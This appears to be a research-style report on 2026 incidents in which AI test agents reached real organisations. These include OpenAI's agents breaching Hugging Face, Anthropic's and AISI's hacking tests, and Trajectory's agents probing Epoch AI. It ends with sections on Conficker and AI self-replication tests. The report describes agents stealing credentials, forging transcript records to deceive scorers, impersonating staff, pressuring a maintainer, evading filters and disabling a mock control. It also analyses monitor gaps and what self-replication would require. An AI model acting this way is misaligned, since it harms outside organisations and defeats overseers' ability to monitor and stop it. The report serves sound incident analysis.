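Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system in which a language model sorts security signals and identifies related ones. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response somewhat.

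Hugging Face's staff then had to work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events. Most of the agents' actions had failed, but staff still had to separate these from the rest, and Fortune (2026) quotes the company on "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". Hugging Face used AI for this, but the commercial models it tried first refused because the log was full of attack commands and their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, where no provider could block it from using the model, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

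Hugging Face may owe part of its success to luck. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once. All eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues list as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. The investigators think some outside process killed them, but they don't know what it was. Activity had therefore already fallen considerably when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

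The lockout ended the intrusion but did not stop the agents, which were running on OpenAI's hardware. Hugging Face had no access to that hardware and did not know whose models they were, so it could only close its own systems and ask others to close theirs. It contacted Modal, a cloud company, because the agents had been working partly through a computer that a third party rented from Modal. The agents then turned to OpenAI's own research network and continued there until 19 July.

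In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the agents read five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests, and no other customer content. The agents also took four private collections of the company's source code. Schneier compares the affair to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped from the lab, and asks why nobody is prosecuting OpenAI.

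### From disclosure to attribution

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in. It said that it did not know which model was behind the intrusion and that it had told law enforcement. The next day OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual requests involving the package store. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five hours and 34 minutes later, at 17:37. In that interval, agents gained some of the most serious access inside OpenAI. At 14:43 they were reading 956 stored passwords and keys, including some that belonged to the security tool. Over the next two hours they gained control of the machine running the package store and created a new administrator account. Some of these agents ran on a different model from the one behind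 the July intrusion. They regained administrator access using material that the earlier agents had left in the store.

Overnight the responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and closed 311 parts of the package store that they had used for messages. The responders also found credentials for Hugging Face among files in an outside account that the agents had used for storage. They asked Hugging Face to cancel these, and it replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own systems were broken into. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk that OpenAI gave in August, this was when OpenAI realised that its agents were the intruders.

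In its public statement the next day, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This was true of the activity in OpenAI's own network, but according to the later technical report, the activity that set off the alert on 19 July had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found out about that attack because its agents were still misbehaving in its own network six days later and because Hugging Face recognised the credentials.

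| From | To | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First note between agents, 12 May | OpenAI team sees the board, about 26 May | about 14 days |
| First note, 12 May | Alert, after which the test continues, 27 June | 46 days |
| Alert, 27 June | Security incident opened, 5 July | 8 days |
| Rebuilt store online, 6 July | Agents back on the internet, 8 July | 47 hours |
| Rebuilt store online, 6 July | Message board returns, 8 July | 63 hours |
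| First leak from Hugging Face, 11 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents off, 13 July | about 2 days |
| Agents cut off, 13 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, 16 July | 3 days |
| First leak, 11 July | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | 8 days 7 hours |
| OpenAI's alert, 19 July | OpenAI begins stopping the runs, 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| First leak, 11 July | OpenAI makes the connection, 20 July | 9 days |
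| OpenAI begins stopping the runs, 19 July | Last related model version shut down, 29 July | 10 days |

The last delay was in finding every running copy of the model. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that every job using the research model and its close relatives was shut down. On 29 July OpenAI found and shut down one more version, which had been running with little traffic. Nothing suggests that this version had done any harm, but a company that needs ten days to account for every running copy of its own model cannot be confident of stopping it quickly. The time to stop was 78 days counting from the first note in May, or 21 days counting from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July.

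For nearly all of that time OpenAI could have ended everything within hours, because the models ran on its own chips.

### The outside investigation

On 25 July Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, publicly asked OpenAI for "radical transparency", as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports. Four days later OpenAI agreed to let in three outsiders: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

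They worked mainly from a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts. They pieced together the board's 1.2 million entries into more than 70,000 messages and files. Each transcript recorded what one agent did and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. To check that the two sources matched, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board.

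About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90 per cent joined in.

The agents also falsified records. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, an agent had made the record show a command or result different from the real one. Wijk and colleagues found only small and obvious trials. The agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the scoring program, never people, and they did not try to disguise it. The investigators say they may have missed better forgeries, which would have been harder to find. The technical report seems more reassuring, since it says that no attempt OpenAI saw had affected the logs that its monitors and scoring programs read. That is hard to reconcile with the altered output in transcripts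 that OpenAI itself supplied, and neither document explains the difference.

Agents that can alter the record of their commands can mislead a reviewer who reads only the commands. In this case the agents' chains of thought exposed them. Investigators may not always be able to rely on chains of thought, because these agents seem to have assumed that nobody scoring them would read theirs.

### What the investigators could not check

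The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back in mid-August to work with a much fuller set. They say each return visit improved their understanding and led them to revise their report substantially.

OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation, its plans for repair or the break-in to its own network after 13 July. The investigators did not see the technical report before it came out and did not check its claims. Information about times and delays inside OpenAI therefore comes largely from the company, although Hugging Face's records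 support the dates of the intrusion.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. They took no fee but had free use of OpenAI's models. They also write that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by the findings.

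Wijk and colleagues could not read the evidence themselves, which was their most unusual difficulty. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had run about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. They did not find that it had lied to them, though they say they cannot rule it out. They did find an instance where its analysis was too lenient. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis, which they ordered as a check, suggested that the first might have been too harsh.

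This most weakens the claims about why the agents acted and how well organised they were, which depend much more than other findings on summaries by a model that tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. It matters less for the number of messages on the board and the dates of the outage, which hardly depend on anyone's judgement.

### How long the reading would take

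At one minute each, reading the 70,000 messages and files would take one person about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks. Three investigators working ten-hour days for six days have 180 hours between them, enough to read about 15 per cent of the board if they do nothing else. One minute is also a low estimate, because many messages were strings of abbreviations that made no sense without the ones before them, and some of the files were long.

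The transcripts would take far longer to read. Many ran to several million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, each about three quarters of an English word. Even if every transcript had only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and 65,000 hours to read all 1,300, which is more than 30 years of full-time work.

For oversight, the rate matters more than the total. The agents filled the main board in about five days, at nearly ten items a minute. To keep up at one minute an item, OpenAI would have needed ten people reading at all times, each seeing only a tenth of the conversation. Wiener warned about this situation, and Satter and colleagues report, citing four people who know how the company works, that OpenAI's tests produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up.

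Having so much to read made the investigation hard, but it's a poor excuse for missing the board. Staff could learn that agents were sending messages without reading all 70,000 of them. One team had seen the board in May, and the staff on call found it again on 27 June.

### Would monitoring have caught it?

Before the incident, OpenAI used AI monitors to read the chains of thought in many of its large training runs and in most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not in these tests. OpenAI said in its August summary that the monitoring system it had by then would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

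The claim is believable, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, in lines such as "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". But it refers to the monitor that OpenAI was running in late August. By then, the company had reviewed the incident and used hindsight to make its monitors better at spotting this sort of behaviour. A monitor adjusted in this way should do well on the same incident, so its performance is weaker evidence of how July's version would have done.

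An alert 25 hours before the first leak from Hugging Face would have protected the company if somebody had acted on it, but it would have been too late for Modal's customer. Agents had been on the internet for more than three days before the leak, and they were running code on the computer rented from Modal about 44 hours before it.

The more serious doubt is whether anybody would have acted on a monitor's warning. The people who investigated the alert of 27 June correctly identified the agents, but the test went on. A person would still have to decide whether to act, though that should be easier with a monitor, which can describe the behaviour more clearly than a network alarm can.

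OpenAI makes similar claims about other safeguards it gives its customers. In a later experiment, models were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and software from its public products. A second AI model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the cases OpenAI tried. OpenAI had a fair reason to leave some protections off, because a test can't measure the most a model can do if filters stop it from trying. But it could still have used a monitor that only reads and raises an alarm, since that wouldn't have limited the model's abilities.

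### New rules and pauses

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym altogether on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. It then halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, Axios reported on 18 August. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when the technical report came out, while staff tested the new safeguards on smaller runs.

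Under the new rules, a monitor must read the chain of thought in every training run and test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For the more powerful Astra models, this also applies to ordinary use with tools. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

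The last rule matters most because it changes what happens when people are unsure. On 27 June the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule it would have stopped unless somebody could show that the alert was mistaken, and the alert was correct. On 19 July responders paged at 12:03 would have had to pause the runs by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents were reading the stored passwords. Both examples assume that OpenAI would have put the alerts in the most serious category, which it might not have done on 27 June.

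The rule will also stop some harmless work. If one test run in a thousand set off a false alert rated serious, a batch of 20,000 runs would page staff 20 times, and people who are often paged for nothing learn to dismiss alerts quickly. OpenAI gives no figure for false alerts.

OpenAI also needs to be able to pause tests. In July it had no tool to find and halt every test of a given type across the company. It was still building one, along with a system to end a test automatically if nobody responds to the alert. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases. This would remove the delay while people decide, but the shutdown system would need to run somewhere the agents couldn't reach, because in July they had obtained credentials for the security tool.

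### The September incident

On 20 September, 25 days after OpenAI published these rules, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent queries to a chatbot outside the company, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and use that gave its most capable models access to tools. The Associated Press instead linked the wider pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

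The filter failed to keep an agent off the internet, as the sandbox had in July, even though OpenAI had spent much of the time between strengthening its network controls. OpenAI responded much better in September. In July, the tests kept running for most of the 13 days between the agents' return to the internet and OpenAI's public statement. In September, OpenAI stopped the run, began the wider pause and reported the incident within five days. It said it would resume the paused work only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

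## AI tests that reached real organisations

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its test agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then checked its own tests and found that its models had broken into three organisations. More cases became public over the following months. In some, the testers had left an internet connection open by mistake, and in others they had allowed it. Testers can close connections left open by mistake, but agents usually need an internet connection when they are used for real work.

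### Three organisations breached in Anthropic's tests

On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts of its *capture-the-flag* exercises, hacking tests in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. Staff stopped all such testing the same day. By 24 July they had found three incidents in which a model had gained access to a real organisation's systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic sent notifications on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

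All three incidents involved test networks from Irregular, a firm that AI companies hire to find out how dangerous their models could be as hackers. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines online without either company knowing.

The incident with the most serious effects involved four runs of Claude Opus 4.7. The invented company in the exercise had the same name as a real web domain. The model had trouble reaching the invented company, found the real one, copied passwords and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it carried on. In two of them it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

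In another exercise, the more powerful Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. The model then used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

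An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it identified the machine as real and unrelated to the exercise, and stopped.

The earliest incidents date from April, so Anthropic took between 85 and 114 days to notice them. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected anything. A company that doesn't know about a breach has no reason to change its stolen passwords, so the risk continues long after the test. Apart from the research model's own decision, the only intervention at the time came from the registry's automatic security system, which removed the malicious package.

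Once Anthropic looked, it found all this in two days. It concedes that checking the connections beforehand or monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

### The same fault at several companies

Irregular had used the exercise with the unfortunate company name to test models for several customers. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited a real website during one of Irregular's tests after misidentifying it as part of the simulation. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026) also lists Meta among the companies whose models Irregular was testing.

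Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives no dates for the individual runs, but says that the firm fixed the fault before Anthropic's announcement. It also says that all the later disclosures concern the same issue, which came from a single exercise. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's account, which places the three incidents in three different exercises. The shared name explains only one of the incidents, but all three involved the open connection. According to Centers, critics have called Irregular's account "marketing spin".

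Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* mentions a September Wall Street Journal report of a similar case, in which Google's Gemini models escaped their testing environment and hacked three companies. Engadget gives no dates for the break-ins or their discovery, and "escaped" could mean either that the models forced a way out or that they used a connection someone had left open.

After Anthropic's announcement, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. The same caution applies to some of the later disclosures, because several companies announced the same fault at one supplier, which is weaker evidence of a pattern than several separate faults would be.

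These incidents were also rare. Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, and Irregular reports fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. But Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and the company does not say how many of those runs were actually online. The rate among those that were may have been much higher.

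### The UK institute's tests with open internet access

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It deliberately allowed internet access and, like OpenAI in its own tests, switched off the developers' *classifiers*, the filters against dangerous requests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions that models took on the live internet in ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July.

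Most of the 19 came from one agent running on Mythos 5. It tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to put pressure on the project's maintainer. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) says the agent kept this up for 34 hours. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on somebody being careful.

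On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines. By then, up to three days had passed since the first unsanctioned action. A member of the public had challenged the malicious code while the agent was still working, so someone outside AISI probably noticed the attack first.

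When the runs ended, the agents' accounts and files remained on GitHub, the site that hosts the open-source project. AISI notified GitHub before publishing its report on 4 August, and the two worked together to remove them. The removal mattered because agents in later runs had already found and reused some of what an earlier agent had left.

### What the figure of 8.2 per cent means

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2 per cent. If each run independently carried that risk, the chance of at least one such run among n would be

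1 − (1 − 0.082)ⁿ

which is about 57 per cent for ten runs and 99 per cent for 50.

The figure averages over very different models. The Hacker News points out that the 17 actions by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol are counts, not rates, but AISI does give the number of runs for each model. The number of affected runs is a better measure than the number of actions, since one agent can take many actions.

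| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | At least one in 10 runs | At least one in 50 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 57% | 99% |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 25% | 77% |
| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0% | – | – |

These numbers are rough because there were so few runs. The result is consistent with a true overall rate of about 4.5 to 14 per cent, which would put the chance of at least one incident in ten runs between 37 and 79 per cent. The other five models had no incidents, but their true rate could still be several per cent. AISI has also not shown that it tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol under matching conditions.

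The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them. If only three of the ten runs had gone wrong on their own and the other seven had followed their lead, the rate of independent failures would be 3 in 122, or 2.5 per cent, and the chance of at least one in a set of ten runs would fall to 22 per cent. But once one occurred, it would tend to spread to several runs at once. The published figures don't show how many of the ten began independently.

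It's even less clear whether the rate applies to ordinary use. AISI gave the agents a very hard hacking task, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led them to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI also didn't tell them to leave outsiders alone. An agent booking someone's train tickets has no comparable reason to deceive a stranger, and its developer's filters should be on. AISI says it cannot tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

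Filters may also be off outside tests. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, quotes the AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that AI companies have often not deployed safeguards on the models they use internally. Those models can be more capable than any on sale, and the companies using them have a lot to protect. Ordinary use also involves far more runs than any test. At Anthropic's rate of one in 23,500, a million runs would produce about 43 incidents.

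### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI's website

In October 2026 a research company called Trajectory Labs tested what AI agents do when a task is impossible. It asked them for the official answers to problems that don't exist, supposedly from FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test models. The company repeatedly instructed the agents never to stop or give up, but did not instruct them to break into anything or impersonate anyone.

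On 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website for administrator passwords and private test records. Trajectory had not asked Epoch for permission. Epoch noticed the activity and set up a decoy for the agents to query and a hotline for messaging its staff. According to andreyex.ru (2026), which draws on both organisations' accounts, the decoy received 36,411 requests in three hours and the hotline received 487 messages. In some of the messages, agents posed as Epoch employees, or as engineers and auditors who needed the data. Trajectory learned what had happened from its transcripts and told Epoch the next morning.

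The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the website. On 23 October Trajectory found that some agents had recognised the copy and reached the real site. It added more restrictions, but agents got around some of those too. From 26 October Epoch knowingly took part in more runs with internet access. The agents sent another 65,000 requests to the decoy and kept impersonating staff. Trajectory then moved to environments with no internet connection. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026) reports that Trajectory suspended all its safety tests on 2 November, 13 days after the first incident.

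Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports three events in October and says the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not independently confirm this. Hugging Face similarly could not tell which model had broken in in July. If Trajectory had not sent a message the next morning, Epoch might not have known whom to ask to stop the agents.

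TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that Trajectory has admitted failings in its procedures, including the lack of consent, and that the safeguards built into Google's developer service were on. If the safeguards were on, this case is closer to ordinary use than AISI's in that respect, although few customers would order an agent never to give up on an impossible task.

The dates show how much the speed of discovery depended on whether anyone was watching.

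| Incident | Internet access | Date of the act | Discovery | First to notice | Notification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three organisations, Anthropic's models | Open by mistake | From April | 23–24 July | Anthropic, reviewing old transcripts | 27 July |
| Open-source project, AISI's tests | Allowed | 25–28 July | 28 July | Probably a member of the public, then AISI's security monitoring | By 4 August |
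| Epoch AI's website, Trajectory's agents | Allowed | 20 October | 20 October | Epoch AI | 21 October |

### Were these ordinary configuration errors?

Some of the companies involved argue that the fault lay mainly in how people set up the tests. Anthropic considers its three incidents more an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. The models had been told to capture a flag and given false information about where they were. Irregular says that the real domain in its exercise was so poorly protected that most leading models could break in, and that the incident therefore shows nothing notable about any particular model. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, likewise attributes the incident at Irregular to a mismatch between what the agents were told and what the network allowed.

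Several AI companies had similar incidents within a few months because they shared a supplier. The agents' behaviour is also less strange than it seems, since a human security tester who had been assured that every machine within reach was a dummy might attack the wrong company too. The simple remedy is to close the connection, which would have prevented all six of Anthropic's runs from reaching anyone.

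The term "configuration error" fits AISI's case much less well, because the network there did what the testers intended. The instructions were wrong in some runs, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI's mistake was to keep a policy that it had judged acceptable for weaker models. If the term included that mistake, it would cover any arrangement that turns out badly.

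Once they had evidence that their targets were real, Opus 4.7 kept attacking and the research model stopped. An open connection also doesn't explain this difference. Anthropic notes that the latest model behaved best, which may be a sign of progress, but three incidents in three different exercises are not a controlled comparison. The research model may have stopped simply because it came across clearer evidence. Still, if such evidence can make one model stop, the result depends on the model as well as the network.

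In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) calls what happened at AISI "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. The description also fits Trajectory's agents. Their case is a problem for the configuration view, because Trajectory corrected its set-up after the first incident and the agents worked around the correction. A defender of that view could reply that the correction was weak, since it sent agents to a copy of a website but left them online. This reply has some support, because there is no report that agents reached the outside world after Trajectory removed the internet connection, although they did switch off a mock control included in the experiment in all three of the runs that finished.

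The two explanations fit together if the chance of an incident is written as a product:

P(incident) = P(agent can reach outsiders) × P(agent acts against them, given that it can)

Fixing a configuration error lowers the first factor, almost to zero in a sealed test. AISI had set the first factor to one, so its 8.2 per cent estimates the second factor under conditions that encouraged misbehaviour. The first factor is also one for an agent that handles a firm's mail or writes software with online tools. Better network settings can limit what such an agent reaches, but whether it behaves well within those limits depends largely on its training, instructions and any filters in use.

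Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its test models did, and that clear instructions about which systems were off limits would probably have prevented it. Both claims are plausible and concern the second factor. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Irregular thinks that properly applying existing safeguards would prevent most such incidents today, but that this may stop being true as models get stronger.

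The configuration view also does little to explain why Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for so long. Irregular attributes this to ordinary security tools flagging nearly everything in a hacking test. If one run in 10,000 contained a real incident, even a monitor that wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of harmless runs would raise about 100 false alarms for every true one, and staff might have to read hundreds of steps to check each alarm.

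An attack on a simulated server and an attack on a real company can look identical in a transcript. It's easier to tell them apart by checking where the traffic is going, because only the attack on the real company sends data to an address outside the test. Data leaving the system triggered AISI's alert on 28 July. The institute is now building finer controls over which addresses its agents can reach, and monitoring that can block an action during a test.

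## Copies on other people's computers: the Conficker worm and tests of AI self-replication

The agents in these tests reached other people's systems, but their models stayed on computers that the developers or testers could switch off. That would change if a system copied itself onto strangers' machines. Computer *worms*, programs that spread between machines without anyone's help, have done this since the 1980s, and removing every copy of one has proved very hard.

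### Conficker

Conficker began spreading in November 2008 through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had already released a patch, but a third of all machines still lacked it in January 2009, as Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) report in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*. A second version also spread through USB devices and through shared folders with weak passwords. The worm disabled Windows updates and popular antivirus programs on each machine, which made it hard to remove.

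The infected machines formed a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers that an operator controls remotely. Every day they tried to contact 250 newly generated web addresses. The operators could send commands by registering just one of these addresses, while anyone trying to stop the commands had to block all 250.

In late January 2009 Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of addresses, formed the Conficker Working Group to do the blocking. They mostly succeeded, but they made small mistakes twice in March, and the operators used these to give some machines a new version that drew on 50,000 addresses a day. In April the operators began using the botnet to sell fake antivirus software, and close to a million people paid $50 to $100 for it. Piscitello (2010), a security specialist at ICANN, describes a containment effort that lasted nearly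 a year in *Conficker Summary and Review*.

The operators eventually lost control of the botnet and abandoned it. But the worm was still on well over six million machines in the spring of 2010, according to Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker*.

The defenders had directed the worm's addresses to a *sinkhole*, a server that records every machine that tries to contact it. Asghari and colleagues analysed its logs from February 2009 to September 2014. The logs for 2009 alone contain 223 million internet addresses, but many home computers get a new address every day, so one machine can appear many times. The researchers used hourly counts to reduce this repeat counting and compared 62 countries.

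Infections peaked around the end of 2010, when the worm ran out of vulnerable machines, and then fell by a steady proportion each year: 37 per cent in the median country and about 23 per cent in the slower ones. If six million infections fell by 37 per cent a year for four years, about 950,000 would remain, which fits the researchers' finding that nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. At that pace, it would take about 15 more years for the number to fall to a thousand.

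Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national programmes to get internet providers to warn and help infected customers. Asghari and colleagues found that these programmes had no visible effect on how quickly machines were cleaned up. They suggest that some providers ignored Conficker because its operators could no longer use it. This was short-sighted, because a machine with Conficker was also open to other attacks. About 15 per cent of the internet addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more dangerous program, also appeared in Conficker's logs. The figure was 6 per cent when the researchers matched the lists day by day.

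The Working Group completed four of the six steps in stopping a system (notice, identify, decide and act) within months. It could also see roughly where the infected machines were. But it didn't own them, and most of their owners never knew anything was wrong.

### A takedown that worked

Defenders can remove malicious software faster when they can send it commands. In April 2011 a US court allowed the FBI to seize the servers behind Coreflood, a botnet that stole banking passwords, and replace them with its own server. When an infected computer contacted the FBI's server, the server sent a command that stopped the program. Within about ten days, requests from infected computers in the United States fell from nearly 800,000 a day to under 100,000, according to the Justice Department. The program started again whenever someone restarted the computer, but it then contacted the server and received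 the same command, which gave owners time to remove it.

This worked because Coreflood depended on a few servers and accepted commands from whoever ran them. Conficker accepted only commands that carried its creators' digital signature, so the Working Group could monitor the infected machines but couldn't send them a command to stop.

Other takedowns have had more mixed results. Police and researchers disrupted GameoverZeus in June 2014, according to CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete*, but Asghari and colleagues describe the effort as a tug of war with the attackers. Removing a botnet's operator can also leave the infected machines open to another. After US authorities broke up a botnet in August 2025, rival criminals rushed to capture up to 95,000 of the freed machines, and one group took more than a quarter of them, as Jacobs reports in *The rise of mega botnets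 weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks*.

### What an AI system would need

To persist as Conficker did, an AI system would need a copy of its weights, hardware that can run them, money or stolen access to get that hardware, and a way to survive attempts to remove it. An agent that runs on local weights and carries its own instructions would have an advantage over both Conficker and Coreflood, because it would need no orders from a server. Defenders could not stop it by seizing a server, as the FBI did with Coreflood.

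A self-replicating AI is much larger than Conficker, which puts it at a great disadvantage. Conficker took up well under a megabyte and ran unnoticed on an ordinary PC. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the largest open models at about a terabyte, more than a million times as much. Copying a terabyte takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, and more than four and a half days over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. A smaller model of 119 gigabytes, which researchers have used in tests, takes about 16 minutes at 1 gigabit per second.

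A transfer of this size leaves a trace, but it may not look suspicious, because data centres that do AI work routinely move files this large.

### Early tests

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published the first widely noticed tests of AI self-replication in December 2024. They gave agents access to a computer's command line and told them to replicate themselves. An agent based on Meta's Llama model succeeded in 50 per cent of trials and one based on Alibaba's Qwen in 90 per cent, according to Živě.cz's *AI se umí zduplikovat!*. The agents had to work out which files they consisted of and how to start them again. One tried to fix a fault by restarting the computer, which switched the agent off. In a later study by the Fudan team, a smaller Qwen model with 32 billion weights succeeded in 70 per cent of trials. The agents did not have to break into anything in either study, because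 the researchers had given them access.

RepliBench, a set of tests that Britain's AISI published in April 2025, divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, starting the model on new hardware, and persisting there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 types of task, where a task counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds in only 7 per cent of single attempts would pass the 50 per cent mark, because its chance of at least one success in ten is about 52 per cent (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). The tests also scored each skill separately, so no model had to carry out the whole sequence. The models struggled to pass cloud companies' identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

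AISI reported that success on its replication tests rose from under 5 per cent in 2023 to over 60 per cent in 2025. The tests were simplified, so a model let loose in 2025 would not necessarily have copied itself that often.

### Breaking in and copying

In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues tested the whole sequence for Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. An agent started on one machine and had to break into a second, copy a model and its software there, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

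The companies behind Claude and GPT keep the weights on their own servers, so those models could not copy themselves, and the researchers had them copy a Qwen model instead. Only the four Qwen models in the table were copying themselves.

| Model | Weights it copied | Runs | Refusals | Successes | Success rate without refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | A Qwen model's | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
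| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | A Qwen model's | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | A Qwen model's | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | A Qwen model's | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Leaving out refusals makes sense for judging what a malicious user could do, since that user could reword the request or retrain an open model not to refuse. But it overstates how often a model copies itself when someone simply asks. Qwen3.5-122B copied itself in 7 per cent of all its runs, including refusals.

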